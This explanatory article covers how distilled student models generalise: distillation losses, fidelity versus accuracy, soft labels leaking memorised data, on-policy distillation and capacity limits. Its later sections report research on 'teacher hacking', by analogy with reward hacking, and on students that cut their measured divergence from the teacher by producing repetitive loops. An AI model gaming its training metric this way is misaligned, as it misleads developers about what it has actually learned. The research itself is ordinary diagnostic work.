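# How distilled student models generalise when capacity or data is limited

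## What is a distilled student, and what counts as copying its teacher?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, so it takes less compute to run, and it often performs better than the same model trained on the original data alone. The student learns to match the teacher on a set of inputs called the transfer set. These inputs need no human labels, because the teacher provides the targets.

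A distilled student is rarely an exact copy of its teacher. A small student may lack the capacity to reproduce everything its teacher does, and even a large one is trained on the teacher's answers to only a small fraction of possible inputs. On inputs outside its training data, its behaviour depends on how it generalises. One claim is that limited capacity or data forces a student to drop special cases and learn general rules, some of which nobody intended. Judging this claim first requires knowing what distillation rewards a student for doing.

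Distillation is older than language models. *Model compression* (Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) showed that ensembles, which combine the predictions of hundreds or thousands of classifiers, could be compressed into single fast models, usually with little drop in performance. The ensembles were accurate but too large for a hearing aid or a busy search engine. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) named the technique and introduced the loss function that most later work builds on.

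By 2026 distillation was ordinary industrial practice. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and reported that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream use in China and was prevalent elsewhere too (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, published in The Straits Times). This is evidence that the method has spread, but it does not establish how many deployed models are students. Distillation has also become a policy problem in Washington, and RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) treats it as a growing threat to the American lead in AI.

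### The distillation loss

A classifier produces a raw score for each possible answer, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Dividing the logits by a number $T$, the temperature, controls how spread out those probabilities are:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(v_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j/T)}, \qquad q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $v_i$ is the teacher's logit for answer $i$ and $z_i$ is the student's. The sums run over all the answers. The teacher's whole distribution $p$ is its soft label for that input, as opposed to a hard label, which names one answer and nothing else. The distillation loss is the cross-entropy between the two distributions:

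$$L_{\text{KD}} = -T^2 \sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

For a given $p$, this is smallest when $q$ equals $p$. Many papers write the loss as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and the choice makes no difference to training. As Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, set out, the cross-entropy splits into two parts:

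$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i = H(p) + D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

$H(p)$ is the teacher's entropy, which measures how uncertain its predictions are. The teacher is frozen, so $H(p)$ is constant and training can reduce only the KL term, which reaches zero when the student's distribution matches the teacher's exactly.

The factor $T^2$ restores the size of the loss's gradients, the signals that adjust the student, which a higher temperature shrinks by roughly $T^2$. This matters when the loss has a second term, as it often does. Hinton and colleagues also trained the student on the correct answers where they had them, using $L = \alpha L_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{KD}}$, where $L_{\text{label}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy with the true label at temperature 1 and $\alpha$ sets the balance. A fairly small weight on the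 true labels worked best. So the standard method already trains the student towards two different targets, the teacher's outputs and the true labels.

Take an image of a BMW, borrowing an example from the 2015 paper with made-up logits:

| Answer | Teacher's logit | Probability at $T=1$ | Probability at $T=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 5 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| garbage truck | 3 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| carrot | 0 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

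(The $T=1$ column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) The hard label is "BMW". The student can also learn from the soft label at temperature 4 that this picture looks much more like a garbage truck than a carrot.

Imagine two students, one with logits 5, 3, 0, like the teacher, and the other with 5, 0, 3. The second picks the BMW with the same confidence but ranks the carrot second. The hard-label loss is 0.13 for both. At temperature 1, the KL divergence from the teacher is 0 for the first student and 0.34 for the second. At temperature 4, with the $T^2$ factor, the gap grows to about 2.0. The higher temperature gives the unlikely answers more weight in the loss, but it adds no information, since the teacher's distribution at either temperature is enough to recover its logits up to a constant.

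The best temperature depends on the student's size. In Hinton and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, students with 300 or more units in each of two layers did about equally well at every temperature above 8. Students with only 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4, probably because a very small student lacks the capacity to reproduce the teacher's very low probabilities, which higher temperatures emphasise.

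In the same experiments, a large network made 67 errors on the test digits, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft labels, it made 74. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation because the 146-error network had no regularisation, the usual protection against overfitting. The researchers then removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student still recognised most of the 3s in the test set, missing 133 out of 1,010. Most of its errors occurred because a single number, the bias for the answer "3", was too low. After the researchers raised that bias, the student missed 14. They chose the correction using the test set, so the resulting 98.6% accuracy on 3s is a generous figure. The student had not trained on any 3s, so it must have learned their shape from the teacher's soft labels on other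 digits.

### Three forms of distillation for language models

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Each step is therefore a classification problem, so the loss above applies to it. Unlike in ordinary classification, the input to each step includes the text so far, which a person or a model must have written.

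The most direct form is to match token probabilities on a fixed set of texts. With $p$ for the teacher and $q$ for the student as before, the loss for a prompt $x$ and a text $y$ is

$$\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{n=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the text and $y_{<n}$ stands for the tokens before position $n$. This is rich supervision, a whole distribution at every position, but it requires access to the teacher's probabilities.

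A student can also be fine-tuned on text the teacher wrote, without using the teacher's token probabilities. The teacher answers a set of prompts, and the student learns to predict those answers token by token, as if a person had written them. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) introduced this method for machine translation. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for machine translation, calls it "hard" distillation and calls token matching "soft". Kim and Rush kept only the best translation that a search procedure could find for each sentence. In their German–English data, that translation held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Training on such translations was still enough for a student with two layers of 500 units to roughly match a teacher with four layers of 1,000, while running ten times as fast.

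Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* points out that if developers instead sample the texts at random from the teacher, the samples give an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, so the objective is the same as in token matching. This equivalence holds on average over many samples, but a student with little data sees only a few, whereas soft labels would give it the full distribution.

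Both of these forms train the student on text it did not write. Once deployed, the student has to continue from its own words, and an early mistake can lead it into text that no teacher would have produced and no training example covered. Song and Zheng cite an older result from imitation learning that small errors can compound, so that in the worst case the total error grows with the square of the sequence length. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose moves come in positions a novice will seldom reach.

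In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) keeps the token-matching formula and changes only the source of $y$, which is sampled from the student. The students tested were about 4 to 38 times smaller than their teacher. Averaged over those sizes, their gains were 2.1 times those from the usual methods in summarisation, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic reasoning. The students had already been through supervised fine-tuning, because the teacher's scores are useful only once the student can write passable text.

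Many on-policy systems also minimise the reverse KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$, instead of the forward KL. Forward KL penalises the student most for giving almost no probability to outputs the teacher rates as likely, while reverse KL penalises it most for favouring outputs the teacher rates as unlikely. Both have the same optimum if the student can match the teacher exactly, so the choice matters mainly when it can't. In the implementations that need the least compute, the teacher scores only the token the student sampled. Song and Zheng note that a token the teacher rates as likely but the student almost never produces therefore gets little direct correction.

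On-policy distillation is appealing partly because it takes less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab quotes figures from the team behind Qwen3, a family of Chinese models. The student started at 55.0% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The Lab then ran its own version of the method and raised a student's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) counts this result as independent confirmation that the method is efficient.

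### Matching the teacher, being right, and doing what the developer wants

These results are all task scores, which do not show whether the student copied its teacher. A student's fidelity is how closely its outputs match the teacher's on inputs outside the transfer set. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measure fidelity on test data by the share of inputs on which both models give the same top answer and by the average KL divergence between their full distributions. The second measure can reveal a student that picks the same answers for different reasons, as with the carrot above.

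A student's agreement with its teacher has to be compared with a baseline, because good models agree when they are both right, even if neither has copied the other. Stanton and colleagues imagine three models trained separately, with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one must agree with the strongest on at least 70%. As a control, the researchers distil a second student from an unrelated teacher and measure how often it agrees with the first teacher. The first student's agreement with its teacher is a sign of copying only if it exceeds that level.

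Accuracy compares the student with the truth. Distillation papers often call accuracy on new data "generalisation", a narrower use of the word than the one above. Accuracy and fidelity constrain each other only loosely. Suppose a teacher is right 90% of the time and a student agrees with it 90% of the time. The student's accuracy could be anything from 80% to 100%, depending on whether it disagrees with the teacher's correct answers or with its mistakes. A perfect copy has exactly its teacher's accuracy, so a student that is more accurate than its teacher has, to that extent, failed to copy it. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between fidelity and performance.

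In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, missing that the ice cubes melt and the correct answer is zero. The teacher, a larger model that solves the problem correctly, gave low probability to the tokens that began the student's wrong steps. But it did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from what the student had already written. The score measured whether the teacher would have continued the student's text in the same way, not whether the answer was correct.

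Intended behaviour is what the developer wants the student to do. It can differ from what the teacher does, and an accuracy benchmark may not test for it. If a teacher is excellent at mathematics but also agrees with whatever its users believe, a student could match it closely and score well on mathematics while behaving in a way its developer would never have asked for. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means desirable behaviour, but specifies that this means desirable from the teacher's point of view. Agarwal and colleagues allow that imitation may be only a proxy for the real goal. They add a reward for that goal to the training objective, which works to the extent that the goal can be written as a reward.

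### Where copying fails

A distilled student can go wrong in three ways. It can fail to copy a good teacher, losing an ability or habit that the developer wanted it to keep. It can copy a flawed teacher, in which case high fidelity is the problem. Or it can match the teacher on the transfer set but differ elsewhere. This third failure is also a loss of fidelity, but it needs its own category because the training loss does not reveal it. Hinton and colleagues produced an extreme case by distilling their digit network on 7s and 8s alone. The student got 47.3% of the full test set wrong. Lowering its biases towards 7 and 8 cut that to 13.2%, which shows that the student had acquired much of the teacher's knowledge and that many of its errors came from those biases.

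Limited capacity, limited data and imperfect optimisation can each prevent a student from copying its teacher faithfully. Capacity is the range of functions that a model can represent and find by training. Parameter count is only a rough proxy for it. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana trained shallow networks to accuracies that only deep ones had reached before, in some cases with no more parameters than the deep networks had. A student with too little capacity may even do worse with a stronger teacher, a finding known as the capacity gap. Data is a constraint because many functions can match the teacher on any finite transfer set but differ from it elsewhere. Optimisation is a constraint because training can settle on a poor match to the teacher even when the student could represent a better one.

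A student with unlimited capacity, unlimited data and perfect training would reproduce every flaw in its teacher. Limits on capacity, data or training affect which of the teacher's habits transfer, and the good habits are not necessarily more likely to transfer than the bad ones.

Where a student disagrees with its teacher roughly indicates which constraint is responsible. If the student agrees with the teacher on the transfer set but not on new inputs, the data did not fully determine the teacher's behaviour. If it disagrees even on the transfer set, the cause is capacity or optimisation, and giving the student the same architecture as the teacher rules out size. Stanton and colleagues did this, and many of their students still disagreed with their teachers.

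## Why does a student differ from a teacher it is large enough to copy?

A student with the same architecture as its teacher could match it exactly by having the same weights, so any mismatch must come from the data or the training process. Stanton and colleagues tested both explanations in this setting, called self-distillation. They trained the student only on the teacher's soft labels, because true labels could pull it away from the teacher.

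Copying worked in the easiest case. The researchers trained LeNet-5, a small image network, on only 200 handwritten digits, and it reached about 85% accuracy. They then distilled it into another network with the same architecture, using the teacher's soft labels on up to 700,000 images of handwritten characters. With enough images, the student's top answer matched the teacher's on more than 99% of the test digits. Since the teacher was wrong on about 15% of those digits, the student must have copied nearly all of its mistakes.

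Copying was much harder for ResNet-56, a deeper network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Adding 50,000 synthetic images to the transfer set raised the agreement between student and teacher, but agreement stayed below 80%. With the smallest transfer set, the student was more accurate than the teacher, and its accuracy fell towards the teacher's as it copied the teacher more closely. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks and more accurate than the student, closer copying slightly improved the student's accuracy. So closer copying improves accuracy mainly when the teacher is clearly the better model.

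Students also had low fidelity with another family of image networks, on the larger ImageNet collection, and when classifying film reviews. Giving the student more capacity than a single ResNet-56 barely changed how well it copied an ensemble.

### More data, and training that fails on it

If the transfer set does not fully determine the teacher's behaviour, more varied data should help the student copy it. Stanton and colleagues tested this by distilling an ensemble of five networks into a single network. They rotated images, flipped them, changed their colours, blended pairs of them and generated new ones. The best recipe, blending at temperature 4, brought agreement on test images to 86%, compared with 84.5% for ordinary crops and flips at the same temperature. These figures overstate how much the student copied, because students distilled from an unrelated teacher in many cases agreed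 with the ensemble nearly as often.

The student may differ from its teacher because it usually trains on the same images. To test this, the researchers split CIFAR-100 in half and trained the teacher on one half. A student distilled on the other half agreed with the teacher more often, but was less accurate, than a student distilled on the teacher's half. The best agreement was still only about 85%.

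More varied training data gives the student more information about the teacher but makes the teacher harder to match on that data. With ordinary crops and flips, the ResNet-56 student matched its teacher almost perfectly on the training images. Adding 50,000 synthetic images lowered that agreement to 95%. Rotations, vertical flips and colour changes each lowered it to between 80% and 90%, and all three together lowered it to 60% in self-distillation. Yet using all three gave better agreement on test images than some training sets that the student had matched much more closely.

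To find out why, the researchers turned to a smaller network, ResNet-20, which could not match its teacher even on lightly altered training images. After 300 passes through the data, it agreed with the teacher on 79% of them. After 5,000 passes, far more than anyone normally uses, the figure was 83.3%. Switching to Adam, another common optimiser, made it worse. They then started the student part of the way towards the answer, by blending the trained teacher's weights $\theta_t$ with random weights $\theta_r$:

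$$\theta_s = \lambda\,\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_r$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or below, training still converged to a student that matched the teacher poorly. At 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. A perfect solution existed in every case, but training that started far from it ended in a different region of weights, where small changes no longer improved the match.

Starting the student from the same random weights that the teacher had started from did not help. Agreement on test images was 77.1%, against 77.2% for students with fresh random weights. What mattered here was being close to the trained teacher. (Shared starting weights do matter for the traits that students pick up from unrelated data, which a later section covers.)

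### Accuracy gains without copying in language models

Language models show a similar split between accuracy and fidelity. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* covers 14 reasoning tasks and students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from the Qwen-2.5 and Llama 3 families. Distillation improved the smallest Qwen student's performance in mathematics by 10.4% over ordinary fine-tuning, but the 7-billion-parameter student's by only 0.2%.

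The researchers measured fidelity by how often the student gave the teacher's final answer and by how much the words and phrases in its written reasoning overlapped with the teacher's (its BLEU score). Distillation made the students' reasoning more like the teacher's than fine-tuning did. But across students, the rank correlation between BLEU score and performance was 0.01 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and was not statistically significant on any of the six mathematics tasks. On MultiArith, one of the six, students that agreed more often with the teacher's final answers tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.63.

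A low BLEU score could just mean that the student had paraphrased its teacher, so the researchers also used a measure based on sentence meaning. It ranked the students almost identically. The students did need a good signal from the teacher. When the same study added heavy random noise to the teacher's logits, a 0.5-billion-parameter student's accuracy in mathematics fell from 55.87% to 5.85%. But the students that learned most from the teacher did not reliably reason as it did.

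This study can't show why fidelity was low, because capacity, data and optimisation could all have contributed. Its students were smaller than their teachers and were trained with LoRA, which changes a model only through small low-rank matrices. Stanton and colleagues' self-distillation experiments remain the cleaner evidence that a student can differ from its teacher even when it has enough capacity to match it.

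### What an incomplete transfer set leaves open

A linear model shows what missing data leaves open. Suppose the teacher computes a single logit $w^\star \cdot x$ from an input $x$ with $d$ features. The transfer set has $n$ inputs, which form the rows of a matrix $X$. A student with weights $w$ matches the teacher on all of them whenever

$$Xw = Xw^\star, \quad\text{that is,}\quad w = w^\star + v \ \text{ with } \ Xv = 0.$$

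If $n$ is smaller than $d$, infinitely many choices of $v$ satisfy this. The students they define all match the teacher exactly on the transfer set, but give different outputs on new inputs that are not linear combinations of the old ones. Gradient descent from zero weights finds the student with the smallest weights. This student ignores any part of a new input that lies in a direction the transfer set did not cover, so its behaviour in those directions is determined by the training method rather than the teacher.

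Once the transfer set has $d$ independent inputs, only $v = 0$ is left and the student must equal the teacher. *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021) proves this for linear students and shows that adding data never makes the student a worse copy. The deep networks above followed this pattern less closely because more data also made the training problem harder, whereas in the linear case training finds the best solution.

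For most real tasks the transfer set determines some parts of the teacher's behaviour and not others. The experiment without 3s in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* is a good example, and its full error counts are more revealing than the result for 3s alone:

| Student trained without 3s | Errors on 3s | Errors on other digits | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 133 | 73 | 206 |
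| After raising the bias for "3" by 3.5 | 14 | 95 | 109 |

The student had not learned from the soft labels how readily to answer "3", because none of the images it saw showed a 3. The correction fixed most of the errors on 3s but caused 22 more on the other digits. Hinton and colleagues found the correction by searching the test set, which *Revisiting Distillation and Incremental Classifier Learning* (2018) points out developers can't do in practice.

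A student can also inherit some of its teacher's behaviour on types of image missing from the transfer set. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022), a teacher learned to read digits in three styles, including coloured ones, while its students trained only on the original black-and-white digits. The students still inherited some of the teacher's behaviour on the coloured digits. That was useful here, but a student could inherit a flaw in the same way, even if no image in the transfer set reveals it.

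### Soft labels can reveal what the teacher memorised

In these digit experiments, the missing cases resembled the ones the student saw. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) removed that resemblance in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*. They trained a teacher on random inputs with random labels, which it could only memorise. They then trained a student on the teacher's soft labels for some of these examples and tested it on the rest. No rule connects the examples, so a student trained on hard labels can do no better than guess. In a small demonstration with three classes, a hard-label student classified about 30% of the held-out examples correctly, and a soft-label student about 50%.

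The student can learn the held-out answers from soft labels because each label depends on all the teacher's weights, which also store those answers. The researchers worked out when this is possible for a linear teacher and student with two classes. Let the teacher memorise $n$ examples with $d$ features each, and let $\alpha = n/d$. The student sees a fraction $\rho$ of the examples. Each soft label reveals one logit, which gives one linear equation for the teacher's $d$ unknown weights, so the student can solve for all of them once $\rho n \geq d$, or $\alpha \geq 1/\rho$. The teacher can memorise random labels only up to $\alpha \approx 2$.

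| Regime | Condition | Student's accuracy on held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no leakage | $\alpha$ well below $1/\rho$ | under 55%, where guessing gives 50% |
| Partial leakage | $\alpha$ closer to $1/\rho$ | 55% to 99% |
| Full recovery | $\alpha$ between $1/\rho$ and about 2 | at least 99% |
| Teacher fails to memorise | $\alpha$ above about 2 | falls, because the teacher is wrong too |

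A student that sees 80% of the examples memorised by a teacher with 1,000 features can recover all the unseen answers if the teacher has memorised between 1,250 and about 2,000 examples. Below 1,250, it recovers only some of them. A student that sees less than half of the examples cannot recover all the unseen answers, because the teacher would have to memorise more examples than it can.

When networks have a hidden layer, the student can also reach a regime where it has too many soft labels to memorise but too few to determine the teacher. Its accuracy then drops on both the training and the held-out examples. With still more examples, both accuracies jump to 100%, sometimes abruptly in the middle of training. Behrens and Zdeborová suggest that there are two distinct solutions, one that memorises the soft labels and one that reproduces the teacher's whole function. Overload seems to push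 the student towards the second solution, which is more general only in that it completely copies a teacher that has itself only memorised random labels.

A student that copies its teacher faithfully can even miss a rule it could have learned. In another experiment, small transformers learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113. The researchers stopped some teachers early, after they had memorised their training sums but before they had learned to add. At temperature 10, given enough soft labels, students of these teachers could recover every sum that the teacher had memorised but that was held out of the student's own training. On sums the teacher had not seen, they did no better than the teacher, even after training five times as long. At temperature 0.1, the soft labels were almost hard labels. They carried less information and so constrained the students less,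 and with enough data the students learned the addition rule and outperformed their teachers.

Setting the smallest probabilities in each soft label to zero also reduced accuracy on held-out examples, which suggests that the common practice of keeping only the top few values transfers less of what a teacher memorised. In a test using GPT-2, an early language model, on 6,000 random number sequences with 1,000 possible classes, students that saw 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences got 21.3%, 52.4% and 65.2% of the others right, where guessing would give 0.1%. None of them reproduced the teacher completely. These experiments used synthetic data, and mostly students with the same architecture as their teachers, so they show that soft labels can carry memorised facts but not how often they do so in commercial distillation.

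### Why a student needs practice on its own mistakes

For language models, the transfer set has another kind of gap, because text written by the teacher contains few of the student's own mistakes. A short calculation shows where the quadratic growth in errors mentioned earlier comes from. Suppose a student makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each token while its text still looks like the teacher's. In the worst case it never recovers, and every later token is bad as well. The expected number of bad tokens in a text of $N$ tokens is then

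$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon N^2 \quad \text{when } \varepsilon N \text{ is small.}$$

If a student makes one mistake per thousand tokens and never recovers, a text of 100 tokens has 4.9 bad tokens on average, and a text of 200 tokens has 18.8. Doubling the length almost quadruples the number of bad tokens. A student that recovers immediately would average only 0.1 and 0.2. Real models fall somewhere in between because they can often recover, but the gap explains why a student can predict the teacher's text very well one token at a time and still go wrong over a long answer.

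On-policy distillation closes this gap because its transfer set includes the student's own mistakes and changes as the student improves.

The problem also affects diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), students of this type did better when trained on the teacher's text than on real web text, so the quality of the teacher's text did not hold them back. The paper attributes the remaining gap to the difference between the partly filled texts students see in training and those they produce themselves.

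Text from the teacher may still have an advantage. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) compares training a Qwen3 student with 1.7 billion parameters on text from the student and on text from the teacher. On the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, average accuracy was 11.1% after training on the student's text and 8.7% after training on the teacher's. But with 64 attempts at each problem, the student trained on the teacher's text solved 46.7% of the problems at least once, against 41.7% for the one trained on the student's text. The second difference is only one or two problems out of 30, and results varied by about as much between training runs. An advantage would still be plausible, because the teacher's text may show the student approaches it would rarely have tried.

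### Teachers that share the student's origin

Training a student on its own text exposes it to the contexts it will meet in use, but it may still fail to learn the teacher's behaviour there. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) found in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* that whether it learns depends heavily on where the teacher came from. They call a teacher "same-origin" if it comes from the same trained checkpoint as the student, and "cross-origin" if it comes from a different one. A same-origin teacher is typically a copy of the student that has had further reinforcement learning.

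The researchers trained two students, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on short mathematics problems in English. They then tested the students on other English problems, problems in Chinese, and long problems made of several shorter ones, where later steps depend on earlier answers. With a same-origin teacher, the students came close to the teacher's accuracy on all three. Cross-origin teachers gave smaller gains. For the larger student, the cross-origin teacher was clearly more accurate than the same-origin one but produced a much weaker student, which barely improved on the long problems.

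The pattern held across subjects. A student that trained only on mathematics with a same-origin teacher approached the teacher's level in programming too, but students with a cross-origin teacher did clearly better at programming if they had trained on programming problems.

Li and colleagues compared the teacher's 16 most likely tokens at each step with the student's. The overlap began higher for same-origin pairs and rose markedly during training, while for cross-origin pairs it stayed flat or fell. The researchers conclude that a same-origin student comes to match its teacher's behaviour as a whole, while a cross-origin student mostly fits the training problems.

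In the main comparisons, however, the same-origin teachers were the same size as their students and the cross-origin teachers were larger, so a capacity gap could explain some of the difference. The result does fit Stanton and colleagues' experiment with blended weights, in which a student could copy its teacher only if its starting weights were close enough to the teacher's. A same-origin student starts close by construction, though nobody has shown that the same mechanism explains both results.

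Li and colleagues found that the difficulty of the training problems hardly affected students' final accuracy. Students trained on 25,000 problems that the teacher had solved in all four attempts scored nearly the same as students trained on 25,000 that it had failed every time. The researchers take this to mean that students learn the teacher's way of reasoning rather than its answers. It also means that removing the problems a teacher gets wrong would barely change what the student learns.

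Close copying also transfers weaknesses. One same-origin teacher was good at mathematics but worse at science than the student. Distilling from it lowered the student's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, even when all the training problems were in mathematics. This is a problem for developers who combine several specialist teachers and send each one only the problems in its own field. In one such experiment, giving a cross-origin mathematics specialist a larger share of the training made the student worse at mathematics, because it displaced a same-origin teacher that was assigned to science and instruction following but was also excellent at mathematics. Li and colleagues warn that developers should not rely on this routing as a safety boundary and should test the student in every field.

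### Getting closer to the teacher but further from the truth

A student that gets closer to its teacher is a better copy, but it may not be closer to what the developer wants, because the teacher only approximates that. Suppose the right probability for some answer is 0.7, the teacher gives it 0.8 and the student starts at 0.5. As the student moves towards 0.8, it also gets closer to the right probability until it reaches 0.7. After that, it keeps getting closer to the teacher but moves away from the right probability.

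Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*. They named it teacher hacking by analogy with reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in the score it is trained to maximise. They define it as the student's distance from the teacher continuing to fall during training while its distance from the true target rises. The distance from the true target normally can't be measured, so the researchers used one language model as an "oracle" whose outputs counted as the truth. They distilled a teacher from the oracle and then a student from the teacher, which let them track both distances.

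Teacher hacking occurred when the student trained repeatedly on a fixed set of the teacher's answers. At first, the student's distance from the teacher shrank roughly as a power of the amount of training, and the hacking appeared when training departed from that curve. Developers could use this departure as a warning sign, since detecting it doesn't require access to the truth. The hacking disappeared when either the teacher or the student generated new answers throughout training. The diversity of the data was the key factor, and a larger fixed set or more varied prompts also helped.

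This suggests that the main cause was overuse of a limited sample rather than the teacher's flaws alone, because a student that trains on fresh answers also has a flawed teacher. For the same reason, developers should be careful about reusing stored student texts and teacher scores to save computation. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) notes that this reuse makes the teacher's errors persist. The paper's method weights each stored text, using problems the teacher solved as a guide to what the student can learn, which improved results by up to 2.7 percentage points.

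Training on fresh text from the student also carries a risk, however, because the student then influences the contexts in which it is compared with the teacher. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) describes students that reduced their measured distance from the teacher by repeating themselves. Once a text is stuck in a loop, almost any language model will predict that the loop continues, so teacher and student agree. In a controlled test, sixteen repetitions cut the KL divergence between them by a factor of 63. During on-policy training, the share of answers with repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%.

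This doesn't happen with every pair of models. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), one student gained 16.2 points in accuracy without severe repetition. Another learned to favour responses its teacher scored highly, but concentrated on a narrow set of pathological ones instead of learning to reason as the teacher did. Whether the student and teacher come from the same model family may also matter. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) reports that one training method led to runaway repetition with teachers from two other families, within 24 rounds in one case, but remained stable with a teacher from the student's own family. The repetitive students could look closer to their teachers on several standard measures, all of which reward text that the teacher predicts easily. A better check is how well the student predicts text the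 teacher generated, because on-policy training doesn't optimise that directly and the student can't improve it by repeating itself.

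## What does a student do when it is too small to copy its teacher?

A student with too little capacity has to leave out part of what its teacher computes. It also adjusts what it keeps to make up for the missing part, and the best adjustment depends on the training data.

Suppose a teacher takes two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and outputs $3a + b$. The student can use only $a$, so it outputs $wa$ for some weight $w$. Both inputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is $\rho$. The student's mean squared error is then

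$$E\big[(3a + b - wa)^2\big] = (3-w)^2 + 2(3-w)\rho + 1.$$

This is smallest when $w = 3 + \rho$, which leaves an error of $1 - \rho^2$. If the correlation in the transfer set is 0.8, the best student outputs $3.8a$ and has an error of 0.36. It has no access to $b$, but $b$ tends to be high when $a$ is high, so an extra $0.8a$ is a good substitute for $b$.

Now suppose the correlation is −0.8 when the student is in use. High values of $a$ then tend to come with low values of $b$, so the substitute tends to have the wrong sign and the error rises to 2.92.

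| Student's output | Error at correlation 0.8 | Error at correlation 0 | Error at correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.8a$ | 0.36 | 1.64 | 2.92 |
| $3a$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $2.2a$ | 2.92 | 1.64 | 0.36 |

A student that outputs $3a$ copies the only part of the teacher it can compute, and its error is 1 whatever the correlation between $a$ and $b$. Training on this transfer set produces $3.8a$ instead, because that has a lower error there. The extra $0.8a$ is a proxy for $b$ that holds only where the student was trained, an effect statisticians call omitted-variable bias. The student that outputs $3.8a$ is still more accurate than $3a$ as long as the correlation stays above 0.4 when the student is used.

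Ordinary testing, on new inputs from the same source as the transfer set, would not reveal the problem, because the student accounts for 97.6% of the variance in the teacher's outputs there. That figure falls to 44% after the correlation between $a$ and $b$ changes. More data of the same kind doesn't help, since the student would still output $3.8a$ even with an unlimited supply. A transfer set in which $a$ and $b$ vary independently would help, because the best student would then output $3a$.

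The student's rule is simpler than the teacher's, with one term instead of two, but it holds in fewer situations. Limited capacity can therefore make a rule simpler without making it more general.

### Which part of the teacher a small student can absorb

*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) gives a geometric account of what a small student learns. The teacher and student are both two-class linear classifiers. The teacher has weights $w_*$, and the student starts from weights $w_0$ and trains on the teacher's soft labels in very small steps. The paper's first theorem, for a student with enough capacity, extends the earlier linear example to any starting weights. The student keeps its starting weights in directions that the training inputs don't cover.

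A low-capacity student can move only within a smaller set of directions, its feasible subspace $F$. The second theorem says that it ends at

$$\hat{w} = w_0 + P_{X_F}(w_* - w_0),$$

where $X_F$ is what remains of the data's directions after projecting them onto $F$, and $P_{X_F}$ is the orthogonal projection onto $X_F$. So the student absorbs only the part of the teacher's knowledge that the data reveal and that also lies in its feasible subspace. Examples that reveal anything else about the teacher are wasted on it.

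For the student in the example above, starting from zero, this formula gives $3a$ and no proxy, but training on correlated inputs would not produce that result. The proof removes the part of each input that the student can't use, then applies the first theorem, which assumes that the teacher computed its labels from the same inputs. But the teacher's labels still depend on $b$. If the inputs are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, minimising the paper's loss gives a weight of about 3.6 instead of 3. The theorem holds when the discarded part of the input has no effect on the labels; otherwise, the student can pick up a proxy that the theorem leaves out.

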